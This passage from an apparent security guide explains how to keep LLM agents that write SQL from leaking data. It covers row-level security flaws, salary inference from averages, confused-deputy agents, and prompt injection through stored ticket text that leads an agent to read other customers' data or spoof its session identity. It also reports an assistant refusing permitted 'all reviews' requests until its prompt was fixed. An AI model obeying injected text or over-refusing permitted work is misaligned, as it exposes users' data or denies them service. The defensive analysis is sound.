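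Similarly, foreign keys, which require a row to refer to an existing row in another table, can reveal whether a ticket exists. Long random ticket numbers would largely solve this, because nobody could guess a real one. They can't help with email addresses, which people already know. For those, the table of requests from the previous section helps if it has no uniqueness rule of its own, because the agent only records the new address and a staff member sees the conflict later.

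Superusers, roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute and normally the table's owner bypass the policies and see every row. An agent that shares a login with the program that created the tables would therefore count three tickets, even with a correct policy. No error would appear, so the developer should connect with the agent's login, act as customer 1 and check that the count is two.

In PostgreSQL, a table's owner can apply the policies to itself with `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`, but it can also switch row security off, so the agent's role still shouldn't own the tables. Views can also return rows that the policy hides from the agent, because by default they use their owner's privileges. A developer can set `security_invoker` to make a view use the privileges of whoever queries it.

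### Flaws in row security

PostgreSQL's developers have repeatedly fixed errors that applied the wrong policy to a reused query. PostgreSQL can save time by reusing a query's plan, but a saved plan may contain a policy that no longer applies. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-47* (2026), a notice for users of the Julia programming language, describes one such flaw from 2024. PostgreSQL did not keep track of protected tables in places such as subqueries, so a reused query could read or change the wrong rows. Fixes for flaws from 2016 and 2023 had missed these cases.

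A related flaw followed in August 2026. After an administrator changed a role's memberships or attributes, a saved plan could keep using the old policy, according to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14666* (2026). A user could then briefly keep access that the administrator had just removed. PostgreSQL now discards the affected plans after such a change, according to its *Release 18.6* (2026). The desk's policy was probably safe from this flaw because it distinguishes customers by number, not by role.

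PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) describes a flaw involving the query planner's statistics, which include samples of real values from the table. In some tables made up of several parts, a user could read hidden samples through an operator that leaked its input. Here too, earlier fixes for flaws from 2017 and 2019 had left a gap.

In November 2026, PostgreSQL (2026) released fixes for 52 security flaws, including two that affected limits on rows. `DROP OWNED`, a command that removes a role's possessions and privileges, could also delete restrictive policies from tables that the role didn't own. Another command, which inserts a row or updates the existing row if its key already exists, could update rows that a view was supposed to hide when it was used on that view. The documentation had described this second behavior, but the developers decided that users wouldn't expect it, and the command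 now raises an error, according to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026).

PostgreSQL rated the four flaws from 2025 and 2026 between 3.1 and 5.4 on a ten-point severity scale. Several others in the November release scored 8.8, because they let someone with an ordinary login run arbitrary code on the database server. Such code could bypass every row policy, so a database that runs an agent's queries needs security updates quickly. Version 14 will get no more security updates. The newest version is 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) released on 19 November.

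### Working out a salary from two averages

A company may decide to share statistics about rows that it hides. Suppose managers may ask the agent for average salaries but not for any individual's salary. A manager asks for the average in a team of five, which is 52,000, and then for the average without Evans, which is 50,000. The two answers reveal what Evans earns:

$$5 \times 52{,}000 - 4 \times 50{,}000 = 60{,}000.$$

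Neither average reveals a salary by itself, but the agent keeps both results in its history and can easily do the subtraction. The database applies a row policy to each query separately, so the policy doesn't account for what the results reveal together. The manager might not be trying to find out a salary, since it is natural to ask how much one person raises the average.

The database can refuse statistics about small groups, or rules that follow the data after the agent has read it can do so. A minimum group size stops a manager from getting the average of a group that contains only Evans, but Stonebraker and Wong showed in 1974 that it doesn't stop subtraction. The manager can still find Evans's figure by subtracting the total for 99 people from the total for those 99 plus Evans.

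In *The Tracker* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed how badly this remedy fails. Suppose a database with $n$ people answers questions only about groups of at least $k$ and at most $n-k$ people. Let $C$ be a group that is too small, and let $T$, the tracker, be a much larger group that the database will answer questions about. If $\bar{T}$ is everyone outside $T$, then

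$$\mathrm{sum}(C) = \mathrm{sum}(C \cup T) + \mathrm{sum}(C \cup \bar{T}) - \mathrm{sum}(T) - \mathrm{sum}(\bar{T}).$$

The first two groups together contain everybody once and the members of $C$ a second time. Subtracting everybody leaves $C$.

Suppose a company of 100 people has a database that only gives totals for groups of 10 to 90, and the tracker is the 40 people in sales. Salaries in sales add up to 2,000,000, and everyone else's add up to 3,000,000. The total for sales plus Evans is still 2,000,000, because Evans works there, while the total for everyone else plus Evans is 3,060,000. The formula adds the last two totals and subtracts the first two, which gives Evans's salary of 60,000. The person asking doesn't need to know which department Evans is in. Denning and colleagues found that almost all databases have such a tracker and that it is almost always easy to find.

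The database could instead keep a record of past questions and refuse any that would isolate a person. Stonebraker and Wong rejected this for INGRES because it would need complex monitoring of everything a user asked. This method is also less reliable when two managers can compare their answers. A limit on the number of queries is easier to enforce, but two queries are enough to reveal a salary, and an agent may need a dozen to answer one legitimate question.

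INGRES gave administrators a cruder choice for each type of statistic. They could allow it only over a whole table, or compute it from only the rows the user was allowed to see. The first option blocks most useful questions, such as how salaries differ between departments. It can still reveal a new employee's salary to someone who asks for the company's average salary and headcount just before and just after that employee joins.

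Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, offers a much stronger guarantee by adding random noise to the answers. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and let $M$ be the noisy procedure that answers a question. For every set $S$ of possible answers, $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

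When $\varepsilon$ is small, one person's record hardly changes the probability of any answer, so an answer reveals very little about that person, whatever else the asker already knows.

This protection makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. A standard method adds noise with an average size of $\Delta / \varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one person's record can change the answer. If salaries range from 0 to 100,000, one person can change the average of a team of five by up to 20,000. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the reported average would typically be wrong by 20,000, which makes it useless both to the manager and to someone trying to infer an individual salary. The average for 5,000 employees would typically be wrong by only 20.

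Repeated questions make this harder, because anyone could ask for the same average many times and cancel out the noise. The $\varepsilon$ values of separate answers therefore add up, and the company has to set a total budget. If an agent splits a total budget of 1 equally among twelve queries, each answer has twelve times as much noise. Even the average for 5,000 employees would then typically be wrong by 240.

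An agent may also mistake the noise for a fault. If it asks the same question twice and gets two different averages, it may keep trying until the budget runs out. The database can prevent this by saving its first answer and returning it every time. For a team of five, though, it is probably better not to offer an average.

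## How does the database know on whose behalf the agent is asking?

The support desk's row policy depends on `current_customer()`, but the database can't determine the customer's number on its own because every query arrives under the role `support_agent`. The application has to supply the number and keep the agent from changing it, which is difficult because the agent's SQL travels over the same connection.

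### The confused deputy

Programs that act for other people caused this kind of trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

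The operating system had applied its rules correctly, since the compiler had permission to write to that file. Hardy considered several repairs and found fault with each. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file was added to the directory. The code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare extended the compiler's permissions.

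In Hardy's analysis, the compiler "serves two masters". It needed its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one a request relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. A user without access to the billing file would have had no such reference to give the compiler.

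An agent that uses a service account is a confused deputy from the start. It is in a weaker position than the compiler, which ran with the user's authority as well as its own, because the agent runs only with its own. Customer 1's rights exist only in the application, so the database checks only what `support_agent` may do.

Developers have practical reasons for sharing a login. EnterpriseDB's *Application users vs. Row Level Security* (2016) says that web applications usually need their own table of users anyway, and that a shared login makes it easier to reuse open connections. A technical brief from Oracle (2026) says that companies also want to avoid keeping two sets of accounts in sync. But it warns that sharing a login increases the damage from any misuse and causes the audit log to attribute every query to the same account.

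### A leak without an attacker

Evil Martians' *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, from August 2026, describes a confused deputy problem that involved no attack. Evil Martians is a software consultancy whose internal application, Solaris, handles things like staffing, time off and revenue. An assistant, Ocean, answered employees' questions by writing SQL. Ocean could run any single `SELECT` statement, and the code around it blocked changes to the data. This seemed safe while most of the data was open to the whole company.

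After peer reviews moved into Solaris, the chief executive asked whether Ocean exposed them, and nobody was sure. The developers tested it on demonstration data with a plain request for the active reviews, including their written feedback and scores. Ocean returned everything and added a column of reviewers' names, which the developers hadn't requested.

Solaris had working rules, written in Ruby, about who could read reviews. The application enforced them whenever an employee used its normal pages, but Ocean's SQL went to the database without passing through that code.

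Evil Martians considered several ways to close the leak. Removing SQL would have worked, but Ocean would then have needed a new tool or parameter for each new kind of question. Rebuilding the rules as database roles or views would have duplicated the Ruby code, and Solaris runs on SQLite, which has no per-user roles or row-level security. The developers could have added the rules to each query automatically, as INGRES did, but they didn't want privacy to depend on a query rewriter of their own. They did build a system that generated lookup tools from the existing rules. It worked, but they found it harder to audit than the rules themselves and deleted most of it.

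In the version they kept, the Ruby policy for each table also declares which rows and columns Ocean may return, and Ocean can't query a table that lacks this declaration. Ocean can still use SQL on tables that every employee may read in full. For other tables, it has to use a second tool that accepts only a record type, columns, exact-match filters, an order and a limit. Ruby code builds the query from these inputs and restricts it to the rows that the logged-in employee may see.

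Ocean can combine the two methods. In one test, it used the restricted tool to find the colleague an employee still had to review, then used SQL to find the project they had both worked on. When the developers repeated their original request, Ocean returned two assignments but no feedback or scores.

The application supplies the employee's identity, so nothing the model writes can change it. The remaining risk is in the program that decides which tables an SQL query uses. It parses queries with PostgreSQL's grammar, but the database is SQLite, so Evil Martians restrict Ocean to a tested subset of SQL that both accept. A query that the two interpret differently could still get through. A declaration that omits the list of columns also exposes all of them, so a sensitive column added later might become readable.

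The new limits made Ocean too cautious at first. When asked for all reviews happening in the company, it replied that it had no tool for that. The developers added to the prompt that "all" means all the rows the user may see, and Ocean then returned the permitted ones. They test the limits with ordinary code. One test stores a recognizable secret, asks Ocean to print the table that contains it, and fails if the secret appears in the answer or if Ocean even tries to read the table with SQL.

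### Identity in a session setting

PostgreSQL can enforce row rules that SQLite can't, but it still has to learn who is asking. The easiest method is a session variable, a named value that belongs to the current connection. Before customer 1's agent starts work, the application could run:

```sql
SET desk.customer_id = '1';
```

The function `current_customer()` would then read the value. EnterpriseDB calls this simple and reliable when a trusted program sets the value, but warns that it "collapses once you allow the users to run arbitrary SQL". An agent with an unrestricted `execute_sql` tool can do just that. If its SQL changes the setting, the database still enforces the policy, but for a different customer. An agent could even do this in good faith while investigating why it got fewer rows than it expected.

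In January 2018, a user of pgsql-novice, a PostgreSQL mailing list, wanted to stop people from changing such a variable. Someone replied that users can change most variables and that the solutions to this kind of abuse are "social, not technical, in nature". That advice is reasonable for colleagues with database accounts, but it doesn't help when an agent is following a stranger's message.

Switching the connection to a less privileged role has a similar weakness. A session that has become an unprivileged user can later switch back, according to Debian's copy of PostgreSQL's manual. PostgreSQL's advisory *CVE-2024-10978* describes a flaw that could return a session to the wrong user, but it excludes query text from less privileged sources because the role-switching commands aren't meant to confine such text.

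Other databases can lock the value. In SQL Server, any user can set session values, but a program can mark one as read-only for the rest of the connection, according to Microsoft. The lock is off by default, and also in Microsoft's example for Data API builder, a tool that copies a user's details into session values before each query. The risk there is much smaller because the tool's users send web requests rather than write the SQL. A developer who copied the example for an agent with `execute_sql` would need to turn the lock on.

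EnterpriseDB's own remedy is a signature. The application stores the username $u$ and the time $t$ together with

$$\sigma = H(u \,\|\, t \,\|\, k),$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $k$ is a secret key in a table that the agent's role can't read. The function behind the policy recomputes $\sigma$ and raises an error if it doesn't match. The agent can still overwrite the setting, but it can't produce a valid signature for another customer.

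The signed value also needs protection against reuse. EnterpriseDB's sample code records the time but doesn't use it to expire old values. The article suggests including the connection's process number so that a value works on only one connection. Expiry and the process number matter more with an agent, because it can read its own session settings and the value may then stay in its history.

A developer can use a ready-made extension instead. Neon's *The pg_session_jwt extension* describes one that verifies signed tokens inside PostgreSQL. Without a key, however, it falls back to unverified claims.

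### Google: a value the query cannot reach

Google keeps the user's identity out of the session settings. Google Cloud's *Manage application data security using AlloyDB parameterized secure views* describes the method for AlloyDB, Google's version of PostgreSQL. An administrator writes a view with a gap for the user's identifier:

```sql
CREATE VIEW my_tickets WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT id, subject, status FROM tickets
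WHERE customer_id = $@customer;
```

The application then passes the model's query and the customer's number to a special function as separate values:

```sql
SELECT * FROM parameterized_views.execute_parameterized_query(
  query        => $1,  -- the SQL that the model wrote
  param_names  => ARRAY ['customer'],
  param_values => ARRAY [$2]  -- the number from the login
);
```

An ordinary parameterized query prevents SQL injection by stopping the user's value from changing the programmer's query. A parameterized secure view does the reverse, stopping the model's query from changing a value the programmer has set. Customer 1's agent can write any condition on `my_tickets`, but the database always sets the view's parameter to 1.

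Separating the value wouldn't be enough if the query could start the process again with another value, so Google prohibits nested calls to the function and some extensions that open a new background session. The query can't use `SET`, change rows or alter tables. To prevent leaks through query plans, it also can't use `EXPLAIN` unless a superuser allows it. Administrators can set a time limit, which the query can't extend with `SET`.

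Only the application checks that the number is right. According to Google Cloud, the values depend on "application-level security, such as end user authentication". The application must therefore take the number from the customer's login. If the developer instead let the model supply it as a tool argument, a manipulated model could enter a different number, such as 2.

The application also has to bind the model's query as a value, as in the example above. If it pasted the query in instead, it would allow SQL injection, and the injected part would run outside Google's restrictions. For the same reason, the agent must have no other way to send SQL over the connection.

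A single database role can serve every customer, but it should have access to the views and not the tables behind them. Functions need the same care as before, because the restrictions still allow read-only procedure calls.

With this setup, a manipulated model can still read everything the view shows to customer 1 and then give a false answer. It can't read ticket 103 through `my_tickets`, and it can't close tickets. If the desk wants its agent to close tickets, it has to build a separate route for that.

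### Oracle: the user's own privileges

Oracle's Deep Data Security, part of Oracle AI Database 26ai, goes further by replacing the application's privileges with the user's. Users log in through an identity provider, a service such as Microsoft Entra ID that manages accounts for many applications. The provider issues tokens, signed statements that the database can verify. Oracle's *End-User Security Context* lists what the application sends:

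| Item | Purpose | Why the database accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| End-user token | Identifies the user and their roles | The identity provider signed it |
| Database-access token | Shows that the application may connect | The identity provider signed it |
| Extra data roles (optional) | Add privileges for this request | An administrator granted them to the application |
| Custom attributes (optional) | Add other facts, such as a customer number | Authorized code set them |

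Oracle's connection software attaches these items to every SQL request as data separate from the text the model writes. The database checks that a trusted provider signed the tokens, that the database-access token is meant for this database and that neither token has expired. Tokens typically last about an hour. The database then ignores the privileges of the application's login, which needs little more than permission to connect and to supply a user's identity.

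Administrators define what each user can reach with data grants, which resemble SQL grants with a condition. On the support desk, a data grant could let customers see only their own record:

```sql
CREATE DATA GRANT own_record AS SELECT
ON customers
WHERE email = ORA_END_USER_CONTEXT.username
TO customer_role;
```

Oracle's *Deep Data Security FAQ* (2026) explains that only the privileges of the user and of the application's registered identity take effect. If $P(u)$ and $P(a)$ are the permissions that the user and that identity hold, each query has to satisfy

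$$\mathrm{Perm}(Q) \subseteq P(u) \cup P(a).$$

When $P(a)$ is empty, a manipulated model can do only what the user could do, but that may still be a lot. If a staff member is allowed to edit every ticket, a hostile message that the agent reads in that person's session can lead it to edit them all. Data grants can cover changes as well as reading, unlike Google's views.

Hidden values can also lead to wrong answers. Oracle returns an empty value, `NULL`, in place of a value the user isn't allowed to see, so an agent might report that an employee has no recorded salary when the salary is only hidden. A special function can distinguish hidden values from missing ones, but the agent has to call it.

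The application's main job is to attach the right token to each request. A server that handles many conversations at once could mistakenly send customer 2's token with customer 1's question. The token would be valid, so the database would return customer 2's data.

### "Can't be bypassed"

According to Oracle's documentation, the mechanism "can't be bypassed", because a valid session needs an end-user token, a database-access token and the login for the connection. This is a good argument that outsiders can't bypass it, since somebody who steals only the database password gets an account that can do almost nothing. It is a weaker argument that the application can't, because the application holds all three.

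Oracle's *Application Registrations, Users, and Roles* is more exact, describing a "transitive chain of trust" in which each component passes on what it has established about the user. Oracle's *How the Database Server Manages an End-User Security Context* describes a shorter chain for users who have no account with an identity provider. The application sends a username and a lookup key with its own token, and the database checks that the user exists. The database relies on the application to name the right person, much as Google's does. Oracle recommends this arrangement mainly for simple applications and testing.

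When a request arrives without a user identity, the database detaches the previous user's identity. The query then presumably runs with the login's ordinary privileges. This is harmless if the login has almost none, but a developer who adds Deep Data Security to an old application may have left the login with full access. Oracle also lets companies exempt older applications from the new rules, so the agent must not be able to find an exempt application's password.

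Oracle's *Enforce Mandatory Data Privileges* also uses the word "bypass" for reaching a table's data through a view. In its example, an employee named Emma may read only her own row in a table but has broader access to a view of it. By default, she gets one row from the table and all five through the view. An administrator can close this gap by requiring data grants on the table for every route to it, but must do so for each table that needs it. The setting affects only Deep Data Security users.

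Custom attributes can have the same weakness as session settings. The agent's SQL can't alter the username in the signed token, but a policy might depend on an employee number that the application added. Oracle's *Modify Custom End-User Context Attributes* shows that a user with the right privilege can change such a number with an ordinary `UPDATE`, so administrators should give that privilege only to trusted code.

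Privilege elevation, which temporarily gives a request more access than its user has, is the hardest feature to reconcile with Oracle's claim. In an example from Oracle's *Concepts and Architecture*, any employee can ask for salary statistics. The application turns on a role named `COMPENSATION_ANALYST` to call the Java method that calculates them, and the role turns off when the method returns. The database checks that the application may use the role, but the application decides when to use it.

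Elevation is safe against a manipulated model if the method contains a fixed query. If the method ran SQL from the model, the model would have the analyst's access during the call. Elevation gives the deputy a second authority again, and the programmer has to keep the two separate, as Tymshare's programmers did with their switching command. Oracle's brief says companies can limit elevation to trusted workflows so that agent-generated SQL can't trigger it.

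Even a fixed query can reveal too much. Oracle's example, which is meant to keep individual salaries private, returns the minimum, maximum, average and number of salaries. The minimum and maximum are actual people's salaries, and in a team of two, each member can work out the other's.

Oracle's claim is therefore fair if it means that a model can't forge a user's identity by writing SQL, but it doesn't hold for every configuration Oracle supports. The system still removes the worst feature of a service account, which is that every user's agent starts with access to everybody's data.

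### Agents that work for nobody in particular

Some agents have no user whose privileges they could use. Suppose the support desk wants an agent to sort new tickets by topic every night. It has to read messages from all customers, and nobody is logged in. Running it under a manager's account would let it do everything the manager can, and it might stop working when the manager leaves the company. Running it as `support_agent` would mix its queries with everyone else's in the log.

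Oracle's brief recommends registering such an agent as an identity of its own, separate from agents that act for users. Its example is an inventory agent that can read what it needs to predict restocking but can't read customer data. PostgreSQL's ordinary roles can do the same. If the desk adds a `topic` column to `tickets`, the sorting agent needs very little:

```sql
CREATE ROLE ticket_sorter LOGIN;
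GRANT SELECT (ticket_id, body) ON ticket_messages TO ticket_sorter;
GRANT SELECT (id), UPDATE (topic) ON tickets TO ticket_sorter;
```

Because both tables have row-level security, the role also needs policies that let it reach every row. The agent can then read every message, including hostile ones, but it can't read names, email addresses or tokens, and it can change only a ticket's topic. If a constraint limits topics to a fixed list, a hostile message can make the agent mislabel tickets but can't make it copy one customer's message into another's ticket. The agent should have no other tools, such as email, that could send out what it reads.

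Least privilege is easy to apply to this agent because its task is the same every night. The administrator can also disable its role without affecting any other agent.

Some agents need both kinds of identity. Oracle's example is a sales assistant that combines data about the customers in one salesperson's territory with product catalogs and pricing rules that only the agent can read. The salesperson can't query the pricing rules directly, but the agent can repeat them in an answer. A company should therefore let the agent's own identity read only data that all the agent's users may learn.

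Long tasks can make the two kinds of agent harder to distinguish. A staff member might ask for an analysis that runs overnight, but the token that proves their identity typically lasts about an hour. When it expires, the application must get a new token for that person or stop the work. Switching to a service account would let the task finish, but would also give the agent access that the staff member may never have had.

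## Can an agent be confined to queries written in advance?

The agent that sorts tickets every night needs the same few queries each time, so a programmer could write them all in advance and let the model choose only the topic. Developers can similarly write parameterized queries for an agent that answers questions. The agent picks a query and fills in the values, which cannot change the query's structure.

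### Two tools for the support desk

The desk could start with one tool for customers and another for staff:

```sql
-- list_my_tickets, for customers
SELECT id, subject FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id = $1 AND status = $2;

-- read_messages, for staff
SELECT body FROM ticket_messages
WHERE ticket_id = $1;
```

When customer 1 asks which of their tickets are open, the model calls `list_my_tickets` with the status "open". The server adds the customer number from the login, and the database returns ticket 102. The tool has no field for a customer number, so even if customer 1 claims to be customer 2 and the model acts on the claim, the query still returns only customer 1's tickets.

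The model supplies the ticket number in `read_messages`. That is acceptable for staff, who may read every ticket, but a customer's agent could use the same tool to read ticket 103. A version for customers would also have to check that the ticket belongs to the logged-in customer.

When an agent writes its own SQL, the database parses whatever the model $M$ produces from its state $s_t$. With prepared tools, the model produces only the number of a tool $i$ and some values $v$:

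$$(i, v) = M(s_t), \qquad \text{result} = \mathrm{run}(T_i, v, u).$$

Here $T_1, \dots, T_n$ are the query structures the developer wrote, and $u$ is the user's identity from the login. Hostile text in $s_t$ can influence $i$ and $v$, but not $u$ or the structures. A reviewer can also read all $n$ structures before anyone uses the agent.

Tools with prewritten queries can restrict changes more tightly than grants can. A grant that lets a role close one ticket also lets it close all of them. A tool that runs `UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed' WHERE id = $1` always includes the condition, so the agent needs a separate call for each ticket. The server can count those calls and stop accepting them after 20.

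### Stored procedures, old and new

Stored procedures put the prewritten queries inside the database. If a procedure and the tables it uses have the same owner, SQL Server checks only whether the caller may execute the procedure, according to Microsoft's *Managing Permissions with Stored Procedures in SQL Server*. An administrator can therefore revoke all the caller's direct rights to the tables. In January 2005, Sergey Chernyshev recommended on Bugtraq, a security mailing list, that websites use logins without those direct rights. Injected SQL would then fail for lack of permission, even if the website's code had a flaw.

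If the desk keeps its two queries in the connector, the connector's role needs permission to read `tickets` and `ticket_messages`, so a flaw that let the model send its own SQL would expose both tables. If the queries are stored procedures and the role can only execute them, the same flaw would give an attacker much less access. The procedures must still use parameters, since pasting text into their SQL would allow injection, as Microsoft warns.

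Fixed queries also make it safer to keep the customer's number in a session variable. That method fails when an agent can run `SET`, but an agent that can only call procedures can't send that command.

Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a connector that deliberately doesn't accept SQL from a model. Developers can offer stored procedures as named tools, or use seven general tools for tasks such as reading, updating and deleting records. For the general tools, ordinary code builds the SQL. Microsoft (2026) has called text-to-SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age", but its main argument for the connector is accuracy. Models can write different queries for the same question, and their mistakes are hardest to spot in complex queries. Microsoft's code always builds the same SQL from the same input, but the model supplies that input, so answers can still vary.

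The connector is also less restrictive by default than its design suggests. All seven general tools are on unless a developer turns them off, and the sample configuration in Microsoft's announcement lets anonymous users perform every action on a table of customers. To limit an agent to a few prepared queries, a developer has to turn off the general tools and expose only the procedures.

### Google's tools and templates

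Google's MCP Toolbox is a connector in which developers define prepared queries in a configuration file. The desk's first tool would look roughly like this:

```yaml
kind: tools
name: list_my_tickets
type: postgres-sql
source: support-desk
description: Lists the customer's tickets with a given status.
statement: |
  SELECT id, subject FROM tickets
  WHERE customer_id = $1 AND status = $2
parameters:
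  - name: customer_id
    type: integer
    description: Filled in from the login
    authServices:
      - name: desk-login
        field: customer_id
  - name: status
    type: string
    description: The status to look for
    allowedValues: [open, pending, closed]
```

Because `customer_id` has an `authServices` entry, the Toolbox takes the customer ID from the user's login token and doesn't accept one from the model. Google's *alloydb-ai-nl* strongly recommends such parameters for identifying users because they are hidden from the model. The Toolbox also rejects any status that isn't on the `allowedValues` list.

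A developer can easily give up this protection. The Toolbox includes a ready-made tool that runs any SQL, and according to the documentation, this tool is typically safe only while a developer is supervising. The Toolbox also offers template parameters, which let a model choose a table or column by inserting the model's text directly into the statement. This brings back the risk of SQL injection, so the documentation recommends restricting these parameters to a list of allowed values.

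QueryData, which Google launched as a preview in April 2026, uses prepared queries more loosely. A developer supplies a sample question with the correct SQL, and Google's software generalizes the pair into a template. In an example from Google Cloud's *Context sets overview*, a query that counts loan accounts in Prague becomes a template for any city. Developers can also write facets, which are conditions that QueryData can add to a template. One template with $k$ independent facets covers up to $2^k$ combinations, or up to 1,024 with ten facets.

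These templates don't confine the agent. According to Google Cloud's *QueryData overview*, the service "prioritizes" matching a question to the developer's templates and facets, which is weaker than requiring a match. Google Cloud's *Reaching near 100% accurate text-to-SQL in AlloyDB* describes a related service whose model writes a new query when no template fits, using the existing templates as guidance.

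In *QueryData helps agents turn natural language into queries*, Kubik and Brook (2026) present templates as a way to improve accuracy. For security, they rely on parameterized secure views, which keep the user's identity out of the model's reach. At launch, only AlloyDB had these views, so developers using QueryData with other databases needed another way to restrict what the generated SQL could read.

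### Writing the query before reading the data

A model can write its own SQL and still be safe from hostile text in the database if it never reads the results. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) examine this idea for an agent that queries databases and writes Python to analyze the results or draw charts. They assume an attacker may control the question and possibly some of the stored data.

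The first design has no special protection. The model has complete access to the database, can run any Python code, and reads each result before deciding what to do next. People who know neither SQL nor Python can get answers from the data, but a hostile question or stored message could make the agent leak data, change it, or run harmful code. Developers can add filters to catch such attacks, but many filters depend on heuristics that attackers can fool.

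In the second design, the model writes the query and the analysis code, and ordinary software runs both without showing the rows to any model. Suppose a staff member asks for a chart of this week's tickets by subject. Hostile text in the subject of ticket 103 might appear as a label on the chart, but it can't affect the query. The query depends only on the staff member's request $x$:

$$Q = M(x).$$

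With this protection, the agent can no longer use query results to decide its next step. It can't judge whether the results answer the question, or even notice that a chart is empty. It also can't summarize complaints, because some model would have to read them. Even error messages have to stay out of the prompt, since they can contain stored values.

A hostile question can still cause the model to write harmful code. The third design therefore runs the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections the code needs. This can stop the code from damaging the live system or sending data to an outside server, and it doesn't make the agent less useful.

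Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that information can still leak through the analysis and the charts. If someone persuades the agent to chart every employee's salary, the chart reveals the salaries even if the code never contacts another server. The database has to prevent that leak with grants and row policies tied to the person asking. The researchers consider SQL easier to contain than Python because it is more specialized and databases already have access rights.

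Their last design adds checks by people or filters. They think asking the user to approve every step would be impractical, because the number of requests grows with every question and query. Filters avoid that burden, but they block some legitimate requests and miss some attacks.

### Approving queries one at a time

Developers can also let the model write SQL and use a program of the kind HeimdaLLM favors to allow only queries with an approved form. The program can also repair a query, for example by removing a forbidden column. Customers can then ask questions nobody planned for, as long as the resulting queries have an approved form.

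However, the program and the database each parse the query separately. Let $A$ be the set of approved forms, $\mathrm{parse}_c$ the checking program's parser and $\mathrm{parse}_d$ the database's. The check is reliable only if, for every text $x$ that the model could write,

$$\mathrm{parse}_c(x) \in A \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{parse}_d(x) \in A.$$

This is difficult to ensure because every database has its own dialect of SQL. For example, the word `OPTION` can be a name in PostgreSQL but starts a new part of the query in SQL Server. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (An, Mahathevan and Rigger, 2026) tested SQLGlot, a widely used parser that handles more than 30 dialects, on queries from PostgreSQL's own test suite. In PostgreSQL mode, SQLGlot parsed and rewrote 88% of them consistently, but the table names it found matched those from PostgreSQL's own parser in only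 79%.

Test suites contain a lot of unusual syntax, so SQLGlot would probably do much better on ordinary support desk queries. But an attacker can look for unusual syntax on purpose.

An and colleagues found that almost all of SQLGlot's failures in the rewriting test were parsing errors. These are harmless to security if the checking program rejects every query it can't parse, although some legitimate queries then fail and the agent has to rewrite them. A program that skips the parts it can't analyze is more dangerous. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) describes a checker that looks for nonexistent columns before a query runs and skips names introduced by nested queries. Skipping them is reasonable in a tool meant to catch a model's mistakes, but a security check with the same gap could approve access to a forbidden column.

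A developer can avoid most disagreements by using the database's own parser. For PostgreSQL, the pglast package makes this parser available to other programs, and it handled every PostgreSQL query in the test by An and colleagues. Many databases have no such package. Even a perfect parser returns only the name of a view or function, not the tables behind it, so the developer has to approve each view and function individually.

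Magebit acknowledges these limits in the documentation for *magento2-mcp-db-tools*, its query tool for online shops. The tool checks queries with a hand-written parser that "is not the database's own parser", so Magebit recommends giving it only to people who could be trusted to read the database directly. Magebit also warns that approving the table of orders exposes every customer's name, email address and telephone number, because a list of approved tables doesn't restrict rows.

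Forkast reports a way to bypass the list of approved queries in another connector, Postgres MCP Pro. It recommends connecting Postgres MCP Pro under a role that can't read the server's files, which limits the damage when a query gets past the list.

### Predicting what people will ask

A fixed set of queries can answer only the kinds of questions its developers expected. Google Cloud's example is a property search, where buyers might want a sea view, a single-story house, a good school nearby or any combination of these. Each new condition doubles the number of combinations, and "no developer has the time to write exponentially many templates". Facets handle these combinations, but they don't help with a new kind of question.

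But many agents answer a narrow range of questions. Google Cloud suggests QueryData for customer service questions, such as where an order is or how much is in an account. Websites have answered such questions with prepared queries for decades. On the support desk, customers mostly ask about their own tickets, and a dozen tools might cover nearly all of their questions. The agent can pass other questions to staff, and the developer can add a tool when a question keeps coming up.

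Writing prepared queries is also getting faster. Google offers an assistant that drafts templates, and a current model can draft most of the desk's tools in a few minutes. A developer still has to review each one, but reviewing a short query takes much less time than designing a screen for it. But the tools' descriptions take up space in the model's prompt, so a very long list is a problem. Microsoft keeps its general tools to a small fixed set partly for this reason.

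Prepared queries are usually too restrictive for analysts. Nobody could predict all the questions that OpenAI's employees might ask its data agent, so it makes more sense to let the agent write SQL under each employee's own permissions. The support desk could combine the two approaches. Customers, who include strangers and are the most likely attackers, would get only prepared tools. Staff could ask open-ended questions through a read-only role that has no access to `integration_tokens`.

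### What a misled agent can still do

An agent can choose the wrong prepared query or fill in the wrong value. If a customer asks which tickets are waiting for a reply, the agent might look for "open" tickets instead of "pending" ones. The query runs without error and returns real tickets, so the answer looks right.

Google's template service reduces this risk by explaining how it interpreted a question. If it interprets "homes for families" as homes near good schools, it tells the user, who can then rephrase the request. But it gives no explanation when it can't answer entirely from templates and facets, even though the user needs an explanation more in those cases. MCP Toolbox relies on written guidance to help the model choose a tool. For example, the description of a sample flight search includes a prompt rule against guessing an airline code.

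If a prepared query gives the average salary of any chosen group, two calls can still reveal one person's salary by subtraction.

The text a query returns can also mislead the agent. Suppose a staff member asks for a reply to ticket 103, and a hostile message there leads the agent to read ticket 101 and include its contents in the draft. The agent has used `read_messages` twice, as its developer allowed. It can't include a token, because none of its tools reads the table that stores tokens, but customer 2 could still learn what customer 1 wrote.

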